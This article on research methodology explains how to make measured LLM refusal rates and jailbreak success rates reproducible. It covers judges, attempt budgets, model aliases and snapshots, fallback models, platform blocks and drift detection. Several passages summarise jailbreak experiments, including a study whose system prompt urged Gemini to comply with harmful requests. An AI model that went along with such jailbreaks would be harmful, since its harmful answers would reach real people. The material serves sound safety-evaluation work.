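# Making refusal and jailbreak results reproducible: model versions, provider changes and run records

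## What a refusal or jailbreak score measures, and what it means to reproduce one

Companies train large language models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. Researchers call this a refusal. A jailbreak is a technique, such as rewording a request or surrounding it with other text, that gets a model to answer a request it would normally decline. Research on these behaviours relies mainly on two percentages. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a system declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which at least one response counts as a success for the attacker. Researchers use these numbers to compare models, check whether a safeguard works and rank attacks.

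Each percentage comes from a procedure with several steps, and running the model is only one of them. A laboratory that wants to reproduce the number has to repeat every step, or at least know which ones it changed.

### One request through the pipeline

A test starts with a request from a list. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) puts the common lists at 100 to 500 harmful prompts and cites papers that use only 40 or 50 of those, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers picked them. Two laboratories that name the same dataset may therefore have sent different requests. Some of the requests may not be harmful at all. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the ten prompts that one benchmark files under forbidden political activity. It reports that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy,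 seven were borderline and two were harmless.

The tester then sends the request unchanged or applies an attack to it. The same attack can be run with different settings, such as how many rewrites it tries or how many searches it runs in parallel. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changed these settings for two attacks on one small model, and the attack that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50.

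Next, software wraps the message in a chat template, the fixed text and control tokens placed around a user's words to match the format the model was trained on. It usually also adds a system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever operates the model. This step is easy to overlook and can change the score a lot. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one of Meta's Llama models and got an ASR of 77% with Meta's recommended template, 85% with the template from a popular software library, and 47% with no system message.

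The wrapped text goes to the served system, which is everything that produces the answer: weights, system prompt, filters, sampling settings, routing, serving software and hardware. Even small engineering choices can change the score. When Beyer and colleagues stored the same Llama weights at lower numerical precision, the 77% score fell to 71%.

The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same input can produce a refusal on one call and an answer on the next. Laboratories differ in how much randomness they allow, how long responses can be and how many they collect.

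A judge then labels each response. The judge may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or a second language model with written instructions. Judges make mistakes, and their definitions of refusal also differ. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge to record no refusal when a response answers part of the request, or gives a warning and then answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts as a refusal any reply that stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts as a refusal any reply that offers alternatives without answering. A cautious, general answer to a dangerous question could easily count as compliance in the first paper and as a refusal in the second.

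Last, researchers turn the labels into a percentage, which they can do in more than one way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* counts ambiguous responses in the denominator but not in the numerator. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, complies with 20 and gives ambiguous responses to 20. Its refusal rate is 60% under that rule, but 75% if the ambiguous responses are dropped.

### The two rates, written out

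Readers can't interpret a refusal rate without knowing which prompts it was measured on. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports one rate for 500 harmful prompts and another for 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both sets, but developers want it to refuse only the harmful prompts. Refusing the harmless ones is a fault called over-refusal.

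The ASR needs more care. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the i-th of n harmful requests and y<sub>it</sub> the response on attempt t. Let J be the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and K the attempt budget, the number of responses that an attack may collect per request. Then, adapting the formula of Nguyen and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(J,K,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big],\qquad y_{it}\ \text{drawn from}\ S$$

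The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of requests for which at least one of the K responses passes the judge, J, divided by the total number of requests. Nguyen and colleagues include only J and K in their symbol, but the served system, S, belongs there too because it produces every response. The request list and the attack also affect the result, but papers usually name them. When someone quotes "an ASR of 60%", they tend to leave out the judge, the response budget K and the served system.

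Allowing more attempts per request can raise an attack's success rate to almost any level without improving the attack. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that for p = 0.01, this is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks that scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring attack submitted the best of 392 responses per request, while the other had only one response.

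A response can avoid refusing and still be of no use to an attacker, so the ASR is also not 100% minus the refusal rate. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to repeat a published ASR of 43% against OpenAI's GPT-4. They read the responses in full and found that most were vacuous or incoherent. They disagreed with the 43% over what should count as a success, which rerunning the model could not have settled.

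### Weights, served systems and why hosted models are harder

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them as a file, so a tester can keep a copy and run it years later with the same template and software. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and the rest of the served system, and the tester sends text to the provider's machines and gets text back.

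*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a hosted model's public name as a pointer to a configuration that the provider assembles when it receives a request. Providers update parts of that configuration on their own schedules, often without changing the name. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update and reversed the update within four days. The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

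The tester of a hosted model cannot inspect its configuration or restore an old one after the provider has replaced it. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) discuss a 2024 study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same text-labelling tasks over several months. The language models' results varied more from run to run than those of human coders, except for a Llama model on the researchers' own machine, which varied less than the humans did. The size of the effect may well differ between labelling political texts and refusing harmful requests, but the reason for it, the tester's lack of control over a hosted model, applies to both.

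Open weights make it possible to keep the system fixed, but the tester still has to do it. The spread from 47% to 85% in the experiment by Beyer and colleagues came from a single open-weight model. For reproducibility, an open-weight model on someone else's servers counts as a hosted model. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the host may have compressed the weights, added instructions or substituted another model.

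### Four kinds of repeat

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the computing society ACM, defines reproducibility as an independent group getting the same result with the original authors' materials, and replicability as an independent group getting it with materials it built itself. Before 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" only for repeats with the same data, code and model, which is close to what ACM now calls reproducibility. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) notes that repeats of studies on commercial models fit neither of ACM's definitions, partly because the models change. Stating what stayed the same in a repeat is therefore safer than relying on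 either word.

| Kind of repeat | What stays fixed | What agreement shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring saved responses | The requests and the responses | The labels and the arithmetic hold up | The judge or the aggregation differs; the tested model is not the cause |
| Rerunning the same code on the same system | Everything except the random draws | The score was not one lucky draw | The score is noisier than the authors assumed, or a setting went unrecorded |
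| Rerunning later under the same name | The code and the model's name | The behaviour has persisted, even if the system has changed | An error in the original, a difference in method or a changed system |
| Testing the same claim with a new set-up | The claim | The claim does not depend on one prompt set, template or judge | The claim may be narrower than its authors thought; their number may still be right |

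Rescoring takes the least work of these, but it requires the full responses, and few studies keep enough of them. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the logged data were not sufficient for a reanalysis. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider may change it, as Souly and colleagues warn, and rescoring the same text can then give different results.

A rerun on the same system should not have to return the same words. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a repeat succeeds when it produces the same distribution of results, so the original authors have to run their test several times and publish the spread. Only a tester who controls the system can be sure that it stayed the same between runs. With a hosted model, the closest alternative is to repeat the test shortly after the first run and assume that the provider changed nothing in between.

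A rerun months later under the same model name is the reproduction most readers of a published score can attempt, and the hardest to interpret when it fails. Ristea and Mavroudis explain why. If the name still leads to the same system, a failed repeat means that the original claim was wrong or that the two teams measured differently. If the system may have changed, that change is a third possible explanation, and the verifier cannot tell the three apart from the scores alone.

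None of this means that reproductions normally fail. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks under matched settings. Their attack success rates differed from the reported ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. However, they reworked their code only where its result was more than 10 points below the reported rate.

### When a gap is only sampling error

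A score on 150 requests estimates the probability p that a request of this kind succeeds. A different 150 requests would have given a somewhat different percentage, so researchers should check whether chance could explain a gap between scores before looking for another cause.

The simplest model treats each request as a toss of a coin that comes up "success" with probability p. Beyer and colleagues work through an example with 75 successes in 150 prompts. The estimate of p is 0.5, and its standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and p) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 0.041. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, and the exact binomial method gives 0.417 to 0.583. If many laboratories each drew their own 150 prompts and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain p. Halving the interval's width takes four times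 as many prompts. With 50 prompts, the same score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

Suppose a second laboratory draws its own 150 prompts of the same kind and finds 60 successes, or 40% (an invented result). That lies outside the first laboratory's interval, but the second score has its own error too. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 150), about 0.057. Differences of up to about 11 points are therefore within the range of chance at the 95% level, so a ten-point difference is not evidence that the replication failed. It is not evidence of agreement either, because samples of this size could not have shown a true difference of five points.

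The calculation changes if both laboratories sent the same 150 prompts, because they can then compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the totals are still 75 and 60, with 25 prompts succeeding only in the first run and 10 only in the second. If nothing had changed, each of those 35 prompts would have been as likely to succeed only in the first run as only in the second, and a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 10 would occur about one time in sixty. The ten-point difference therefore needs an explanation. This test requires the label for every prompt, which a published percentage does not supply.

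Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably larger than the binomial interval, because random sampling of responses and differences between prompt collections introduce more noise. The interval also doesn't cover systematic error, which is the main concern of Chouldechova and colleagues. If a judge mislabels the same kind of reply in both runs, the two scores can agree to within a point and both be wrong.

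## Recording which model answered

Anyone who publishes a refusal rate for a hosted model should give readers enough information to identify the system tested. The model's name alone is rarely enough, so testers can also record the more specific identifiers in the table, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Identifier | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | "GPT-5" | The provider and the product line | The version and everything around it |
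| Alias | `deepseek-chat` | The name that the tester's code sent | The version that answered that day |
| Snapshot | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | The weights, on the provider's word | Filters, routing, serving software, hardware |
| Snapshot plus route | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` through Azure, with the region | Also whose servers and filters handled the request | Later changes by the host, and often the numerical precision |
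| Content hash of the weights | A hash of each weight file | The exact weights | Template, system prompt, software, hardware |

### Product names and aliases

A product name covers a series of model versions. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in its API (the interface through which programs send requests) without changing the name. Someone testing a chatbot can seldom identify the model more specifically than by its product name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API and found that none disclosed which version was answering in the chatbot. Companies' safety reports can be just as vague. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without matching either to a dated version in the API.

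An alias is a model name that the provider may point at different versions over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it pointed a second alias, `deepseek-coder`, at the same model as `deepseek-chat`.

A paper that gives a jailbreak rate for `deepseek-chat` "in 2025" could therefore describe any of several models. If it gives the exact dates of the run, a reader can use the release notes to work out which release was in service. This only works for changes that DeepSeek documented. A two-week run may also span a release, so every request needs its own timestamp.

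Other providers move aliases too. Google's documentation, which Abraham and Bucknall quote, states that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model". Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so the release date alone does not show which version answered during that week. For OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models, the version behind an alias also depends on the customer's access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, so two laboratories could send the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

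### Snapshots

A snapshot is a version identifier that the provider says stays fixed. Many snapshot names include a date, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, the only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. But a tester can't rely on the date to tell a snapshot from an alias, because a snapshot's name may not include one. The only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is `gpt-6-astra`.

Anthropic's names are even easier to misread. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, and calls it a common misconception that these undated identifiers switch to newer snapshots. Testers should copy the identifier exactly, note whether the provider classed it as an alias or a snapshot, and save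 a dated copy of the page showing that classification.

Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a snapshot, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone measuring refusals, because the classifiers decide some of them. A stricter classifier could raise the refusal rate even if the weights stayed the same.

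Snapshots also expire. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that four dated GPT-5 snapshots will be removed from the API on 10 December 2026. After that date, nobody outside the company will be able to rerun a test on them through the API, even with the exact snapshot name.

### The route, and the hash

A request's route to a model can be the developer's own API, a cloud host, or a router that forwards the request to one of several hosts. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms. Even if the model is the same, the host can change what surrounds it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that one host served the open-weight model `gpt-oss-120b` in a compressed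 number format called MXFP4, while another did not disclose its format.

The model string sometimes shows which service handled the request. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, Claude identifiers begin with `anthropic.`. But Claude Platform on AWS, a second Amazon service, uses the same identifiers as Anthropic's own API, according to AWS's *Available models*, so the tester has to record the service separately. The region also matters, because Bedrock and Google's cloud offer "global" endpoints that send each request wherever there is capacity. A regional endpoint removes that source of variation.

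A model can remain available longer through one route than another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A late replication may be possible only through a route that the original study did not use, and the replicators should then report the change.

A content hash is a short string computed from the bytes of a file. Changing one byte produces a different hash, so two people whose hashes match can be confident they have the same file. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other providers and hosts they examined. A tester who relies on a host's hash must trust the host to run the matching files, whereas a tester with a local copy can compute the hash directly.

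### OpenAI's system_fingerprint

For several years, OpenAI has also included a backend identifier, `system_fingerprint`, in many responses. OpenAI says that this field identifies the configuration that served the request, and that developers should treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system has changed. If the field worked that way, it would identify much of what a snapshot does not specify.

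Ristea and Mavroudis tested the field between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names, in batches of 100 identical requests. They kept the prompt, the seed (the number that initialises random sampling) and the maximum length the same throughout, and set the temperature to 0. All requests came from one account in the United States with the same internet address and access token, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI.

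| Model name sent | Kind of name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated snapshots were only somewhat steadier than the aliases. Even for the steadiest name, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, two fingerprints picked at random from the two months would match less than one time in five. Different fingerprints in an original study and its replication are therefore to be expected, and they don't explain a gap in the scores.

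Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a stable reference, and their data support this. But the study compared fingerprints, not answers, so it cannot separate harmless changes from important ones or show that the model's behaviour changed 37 or 223 times. A configuration includes hardware and serving software, and OpenAI could move a request to another group of machines without noticeably affecting what the model refuses. A matching fingerprint would not prove that nothing had changed either, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers. A tester has to compare responses to find out whether behaviour changed.

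The values did help trace aliases. `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprints with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, 94% of the snapshot's set, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the alias pointed to the August snapshot. `gpt-4.1` overlapped with its own snapshot in the same way.

OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it. Testers should save the field where it still appears, since doing so takes little effort.

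### What to log for each request

For a hosted model, each response should be saved with the following fields.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| String requested | The exact model identifier in the request |
| String returned | The exact identifier in the response |
| Route and region | The host, the endpoint address, and whether it is regional or global |
| Account tier | The usage tier, any special access programme and the data-retention terms |
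| Time | When the request left and when the response arrived, in UTC |
| Request ID | The provider's identifier, plus one of the tester's own |
| Backend identifier | `system_fingerprint` or its equivalent, if the response has one |
| Filter settings | Which filters were on, at what level, and whether another model could step in |
| Stop or block reason | The stop reason, the error code and any policy category |

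OpenAI defines the `openai-version` response header as the version of the API, currently `2020-10-01`, though it is easily mistaken for the version of the model. The request ID is in `x-request-id`, and OpenAI's support staff ask for it, with the date, time and time zone, when a customer disputes a block. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that some requests fail before they reach the API and come back without an ID, so testers also need their own numbering.

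The choice of model can also determine which safety filters apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and that Mythos 5 does not. Comparing their refusal rates therefore means comparing a system that has these classifiers with one that lacks them.

Account details matter because a safety test can change how the provider treats the account. OpenAI says a high volume of risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests can trigger extra checks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. For a time, these checks may run on every request from the account, including requests on other subjects. A jailbreak test consists largely of such traffic, so its 400th request may be checked more strictly than its first. Testers should record the order of the requests, mix harmless prompts with harmful ones instead of running them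 in two blocks, and report any other risky traffic from the same account in the preceding days.

### The equivalent record for open weights

With an open-weight model on the tester's own machine, most of the fields above give way to facts that the tester can check:

- **Repository commit.** Developers often publish weights in repositories that use Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a Git branch moves by design and that a maintainer can move or delete a tag, whereas Git derives a commit's identifier from its content. Record the full commit identifier, not "main" or "v1.0".
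- **File hashes.** These catch a damaged download or a local edit, and they allow someone who got the weights elsewhere to confirm that the files match.
- **Tokenizer.** This is the component that splits text into tokens. Hash its files as well.
- **Numerical precision.** Give the format in which the software loaded the weights, which may differ from the published one. As the Llama experiment by Beyer and colleagues showed, precision alone can move the score.
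- **Inference engine and version.** This is the program that runs the model. Its supporting libraries matter too, and a lockfile (a list of exact package versions) records them all.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends including an open model as a baseline in any study that uses language models. In tests of hosted models, this baseline can help explain a failed replication. If a later team reproduces the open model's score but not the hosted model's, the team's prompts, code and judge are probably sound, and a change in the hosted system is the most likely cause.

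### When a different model answers

Even a correct snapshot name doesn't guarantee that the named model wrote the answer. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on several of its current models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal by default when a classifier declines a request. If the customer has switched on the `fallbacks` option, Anthropic's servers instead pass the request to another Claude model and return that model's answer. The customer can name up to three substitutes or leave the choice to Anthropic. Only a classifier can trigger the switch, so if the model itself writes a refusal, the customer receives that refusal.

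The response shows the switch in several places. Its `model` field names the model that produced the returned message, a `fallback` block marks the point where one model took over from another, and a list called `usage.iterations` records every attempt. Two situations can still mislead a tester:

- **A switch in mid-answer.** If the response is streaming (arriving piece by piece), the second model continues from the first one's partial text, and a single response then contains the work of two models. The opening message has already named the requested model, so a program that reads only the opening will credit the whole text to that model.
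- **Sticky routing.** After a switch, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over the conversation, and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. Those responses have no `fallback` block. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its opening part, so a test that sends the same prompt many times may well get most of its answers from the substitute.

Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), logs both the requested model and the model that answered, and counts the switches between them for each test item. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* adds that Inspect ignores the fallback option, with a warning, on Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Azure. The same test script can therefore measure two models through one provider and only one through another. UK AISI also writes that Anthropic's API does not report why the first model declined once a substitute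 has answered, although Anthropic's example shows a category in the `fallback` block. Saving the raw response preserves the reason if the API returns one.

In Anthropic's chat app, the switch is automatic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the app labels the answer with the model that wrote it and then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation. Any further prompts a tester sends in that conversation therefore test the substitute model.

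OpenAI also rerouted requests when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It sent traffic that looked like a cybersecurity risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* stated that customers could see the responding model in their API request logs, while notices in the product were still being introduced. Anyone who measured GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals on hacking prompts at the time without checking those logs may have measured GPT-5.2 instead. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers a button to retry on a faster model and states that this control will not switch models silently.

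The simplest way to measure a single model is to leave fallbacks off. The tester should also compare the model string returned in every response. An alias can return a different string from the one requested without anything being wrong, but if the returned string changes partway through a run, either the alias now points to a different model or another model answered in place of the requested one.

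### Counting platform blocks

A platform block occurs when a filter around the model stops a request. Anthropic returns a successful response with the stop reason `refusal` and, if the block came before any output, no text. In batch jobs, it labels the blocked item "succeeded". For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A test program that reads only the text will pass an Anthropic block with no output to the judge as an empty string, and a program that discards errors will drop OpenAI's block from the sample.

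The choice can change the score a lot. In an invented test of 200 harmful requests with one attempt each, the model refuses 110 in its own words, a filter blocks 60, and the model answers the other 30 harmfully. In the last row of the table, a substitute model receives the 60 blocked requests, refuses 20 and answers 40 harmfully.

| What happens to the 60 blocks (invented figures) | Refusal rate | ASR |
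|---|---|---|
| The tester counts them as refusals | 170/200 = 85% | 30/200 = 15% |
| The tester drops them | 110/140 = 79% | 30/140 = 21% |
| The judge sees empty text and finds no refusal | 110/200 = 55% | 30/200 = 15% |
| A substitute model answers them | 130/200 = 65% | 70/200 = 35% |

The first row describes what a user would experience, so it should be the headline figure for a served system. The tester should also report its two parts, here 55% refused by the model and 30% blocked by the filter, so that readers can see the model's own behaviour. Excluding the blocked requests is the worst choice. A filter is likely to catch the most blatant requests, so the remaining 140 no longer represent the original test set, and a laboratory with a different filter would be left with a different set of requests.

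When a test allows several attempts per request, a block counts as one of them, because the attacker used a query on it. A rate limit or a timeout doesn't show how the request would be handled, so the tester should resend the request and log the failure separately.

When a block interrupts a streamed answer, the tester should save the partial text and have it judged, because a user would already have read it. If it contains the harmful content, the attack succeeded despite the block. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text, which is sensible in a product but not in this kind of test. Without streaming, the user may never see the partial text, so the record should state whether the test used streaming.

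The tester also has to distinguish a blocked request from a blocked account. OpenAI uses the code `cyber_policy` when it has suspended a customer's access. For customers whose data it does not retain, it also uses that code when it blocks a single request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar escalation for GPT-5, from errors and a warning email to the loss of access for the whole organisation. If several requests in a row return errors, the tester can send a plainly harmless prompt. If that fails with the same code, the account has probably lost access, and the tester should record the remaining prompts as untested, not refused.

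## Detecting changes in a hosted model

No identifier reliably shows whether a served system has changed, so a tester has to compare its responses from different dates. Provider drift is a change in how a served system behaves while its name stays the same. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour but that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date.

Drift can spoil a study in progress, because prompts sent in the first and last weeks reach different systems. It can also make a finished study out of date.

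### How much GPT-4 changed in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, and the June version answered 22.1%.

They also wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. They sent each one on its own and then inside a popular jailbreak, and labelled the responses to the plain questions by hand.

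| Share of 100 sensitive questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sent inside the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's jailbreak rate fell by 47 percentage points between March and June. GPT-3.5 seems to have become less cautious on the plain questions, but the number it answered rose only from 2 to 8 in 100, which chance could just about explain.

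Chen and colleagues also ran each model version twice to measure ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-3.5's survey answers, 2.8% differed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs, compared with 27% between March and June, so chance explains only a small part of the change. On medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some errors and made new ones. Comparing only overall accuracy would miss most of these changes.

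A change in output format can look like a change in ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as returned fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed. Keyword-based scoring of refusals could produce a similar error if the wording of refusals changes. GPT-4's average reply to the sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining why it refused.

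The study compared two versions that OpenAI had given different dates. It shows how much an update can change the model called "GPT-4", but it isn't evidence that a dated snapshot changed. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to monitoring a live service by sending ChatGPT the same questions every day or every month. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

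A tester who checked once a week could have missed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI reversed it within four days. A test made up only of harmful requests might also have failed to detect it, because the complaint was about the model's flattery.

### One Gemini name, two routes

In June 2026, an independent researcher sent 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` simultaneously through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to one of several hosts. Both routes used the same prompts, system prompt and sampling settings. Eleven language models judged the responses, and by their median verdict, 57% of the OpenRouter responses were harmful, compared with 12% of Google's.

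The researcher ran two checks to rule out simpler explanations. When both halves of the test went through OpenRouter, each had 16 successes on the 83 prompts that could be compared. Switching off Google's adjustable content filters did not raise the success rate on Google's API.

The researcher then tested the OpenRouter route over twelve days. The responses carried the same dated version string throughout, but the rates of harmful compliance in successive tests were 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. With 100 prompts, the difference between 35% and 39% is too small to distinguish from chance. The fall from 57% to 19% is about six standard errors, far more than the model's random choice of words could explain.

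The twelve-day series used a different measure from the 57% and 12% above. It counted responses that contained an explicit tag accepting the request, and most of Google's responses had no tag. Google's API scored 6% on that measure instead of 12%, so the last point in the series, 19%, is not comparable with the judges' 12%.

The names of the back ends also came from OpenRouter, and nobody outside the companies could check them. When the researcher used OpenRouter to select two Google back ends in turn, the tag rates were 27% and 2%, though both had the same version string. If OpenRouter sent more requests to the stricter back end over time, that could explain part of the fall even if neither back end changed.

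This study, by a single author, tested one alias through one router, mostly with one response per prompt on each date. The system prompt urged the model to comply with harmful requests, so the measured levels do not describe normal use. The study is good evidence that two routes under one name can differ greatly, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### Sentinel sets

A sentinel set is a fixed group of prompts that a tester sends repeatedly to detect changes in a model. It is the most direct method for a refusal study because it measures the same behaviour as the study. It also works through any interface that returns text.

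1. Choose harmful requests from every category in the study, harmless requests that resemble them, and some requests near the boundary that the model answers only sometimes. A request that the model always refuses will react only to a large change.
2. Run the whole set twice on the first day. The differences between the two runs show how much the labels vary when the system has probably stayed the same.
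3. Repeat the set on a fixed schedule, and at least at the start, middle and end of the main run. Keep the route, account and settings the same.
4. Judge the old and new responses together with one version of the judge. Otherwise a change in the judge could pass for a change in the model.
5. Compare the labels prompt by prompt.

If the tester picks boundary prompts from a pilot run, the baseline should come from a later run. Prompts chosen because they succeeded once tend to succeed less often when rerun, even if nothing has changed.

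*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of prompts whose outcome differs between two versions of a system. That share can mislead on its own. In the Gemini study, 36 of 100 decisions changed between the first two runs through OpenRouter. Both runs had 57 acceptances, so 18 decisions must have changed in each direction. Random sampling would produce this pattern even if the system had not changed. The tester therefore also needs the direction of the changes and the repeat run from the first day.

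*RADE* warns that the measure also misses changes in content that leave the outcome label the same. An answer can become much more detailed and still count as "complied". *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes a related difficulty with systems that steer the user towards safety without refusing. It also found that behaviour varied by language within a single deployment, so an English sentinel set may miss changes in how the system handles other languages.

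Repeated harmful requests can bring stricter checks on an account, so a gradual rise in blocks may come from the sentinel set itself.

### Model equality testing

Sentinel sets test for changes in refusals, while other methods test for any change in the output, using fewer or cheaper requests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two collections of responses could have come from the same system. The reference collection can come from the published weights, run on the tester's own machine, or from the same API on an earlier date. The second option works for closed models if the tester saved enough responses at the start.

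In their main test, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. To compare two responses to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If *k* is the average of that count, P the reference collection and Q the new one, the test statistic is:

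$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=k(P,P)+k(Q,Q)-2\,k(P,Q)$$

The first two terms measure how similar the responses are within each collection, and the last measures how similar they are across the two. If nothing has changed, responses should resemble each other as much across the collections as within them, so the result should be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the responses between the collections many times and recompute the result each time. The tester reports a change at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original.

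The method had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, meaning that it detected a typical change of this kind about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, the method usually detected the change after one pass through the data, even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia.

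"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced responses that differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A refusal rate measured on Meta's weights may not apply to a host whose responses differ in this way, although the difference doesn't show that the host did anything wrong or that refusals changed.

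### The rank-based uniformity test

A tester who has the published weights can check an API by sending it each prompt only once. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, took 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, they collected one response from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model.

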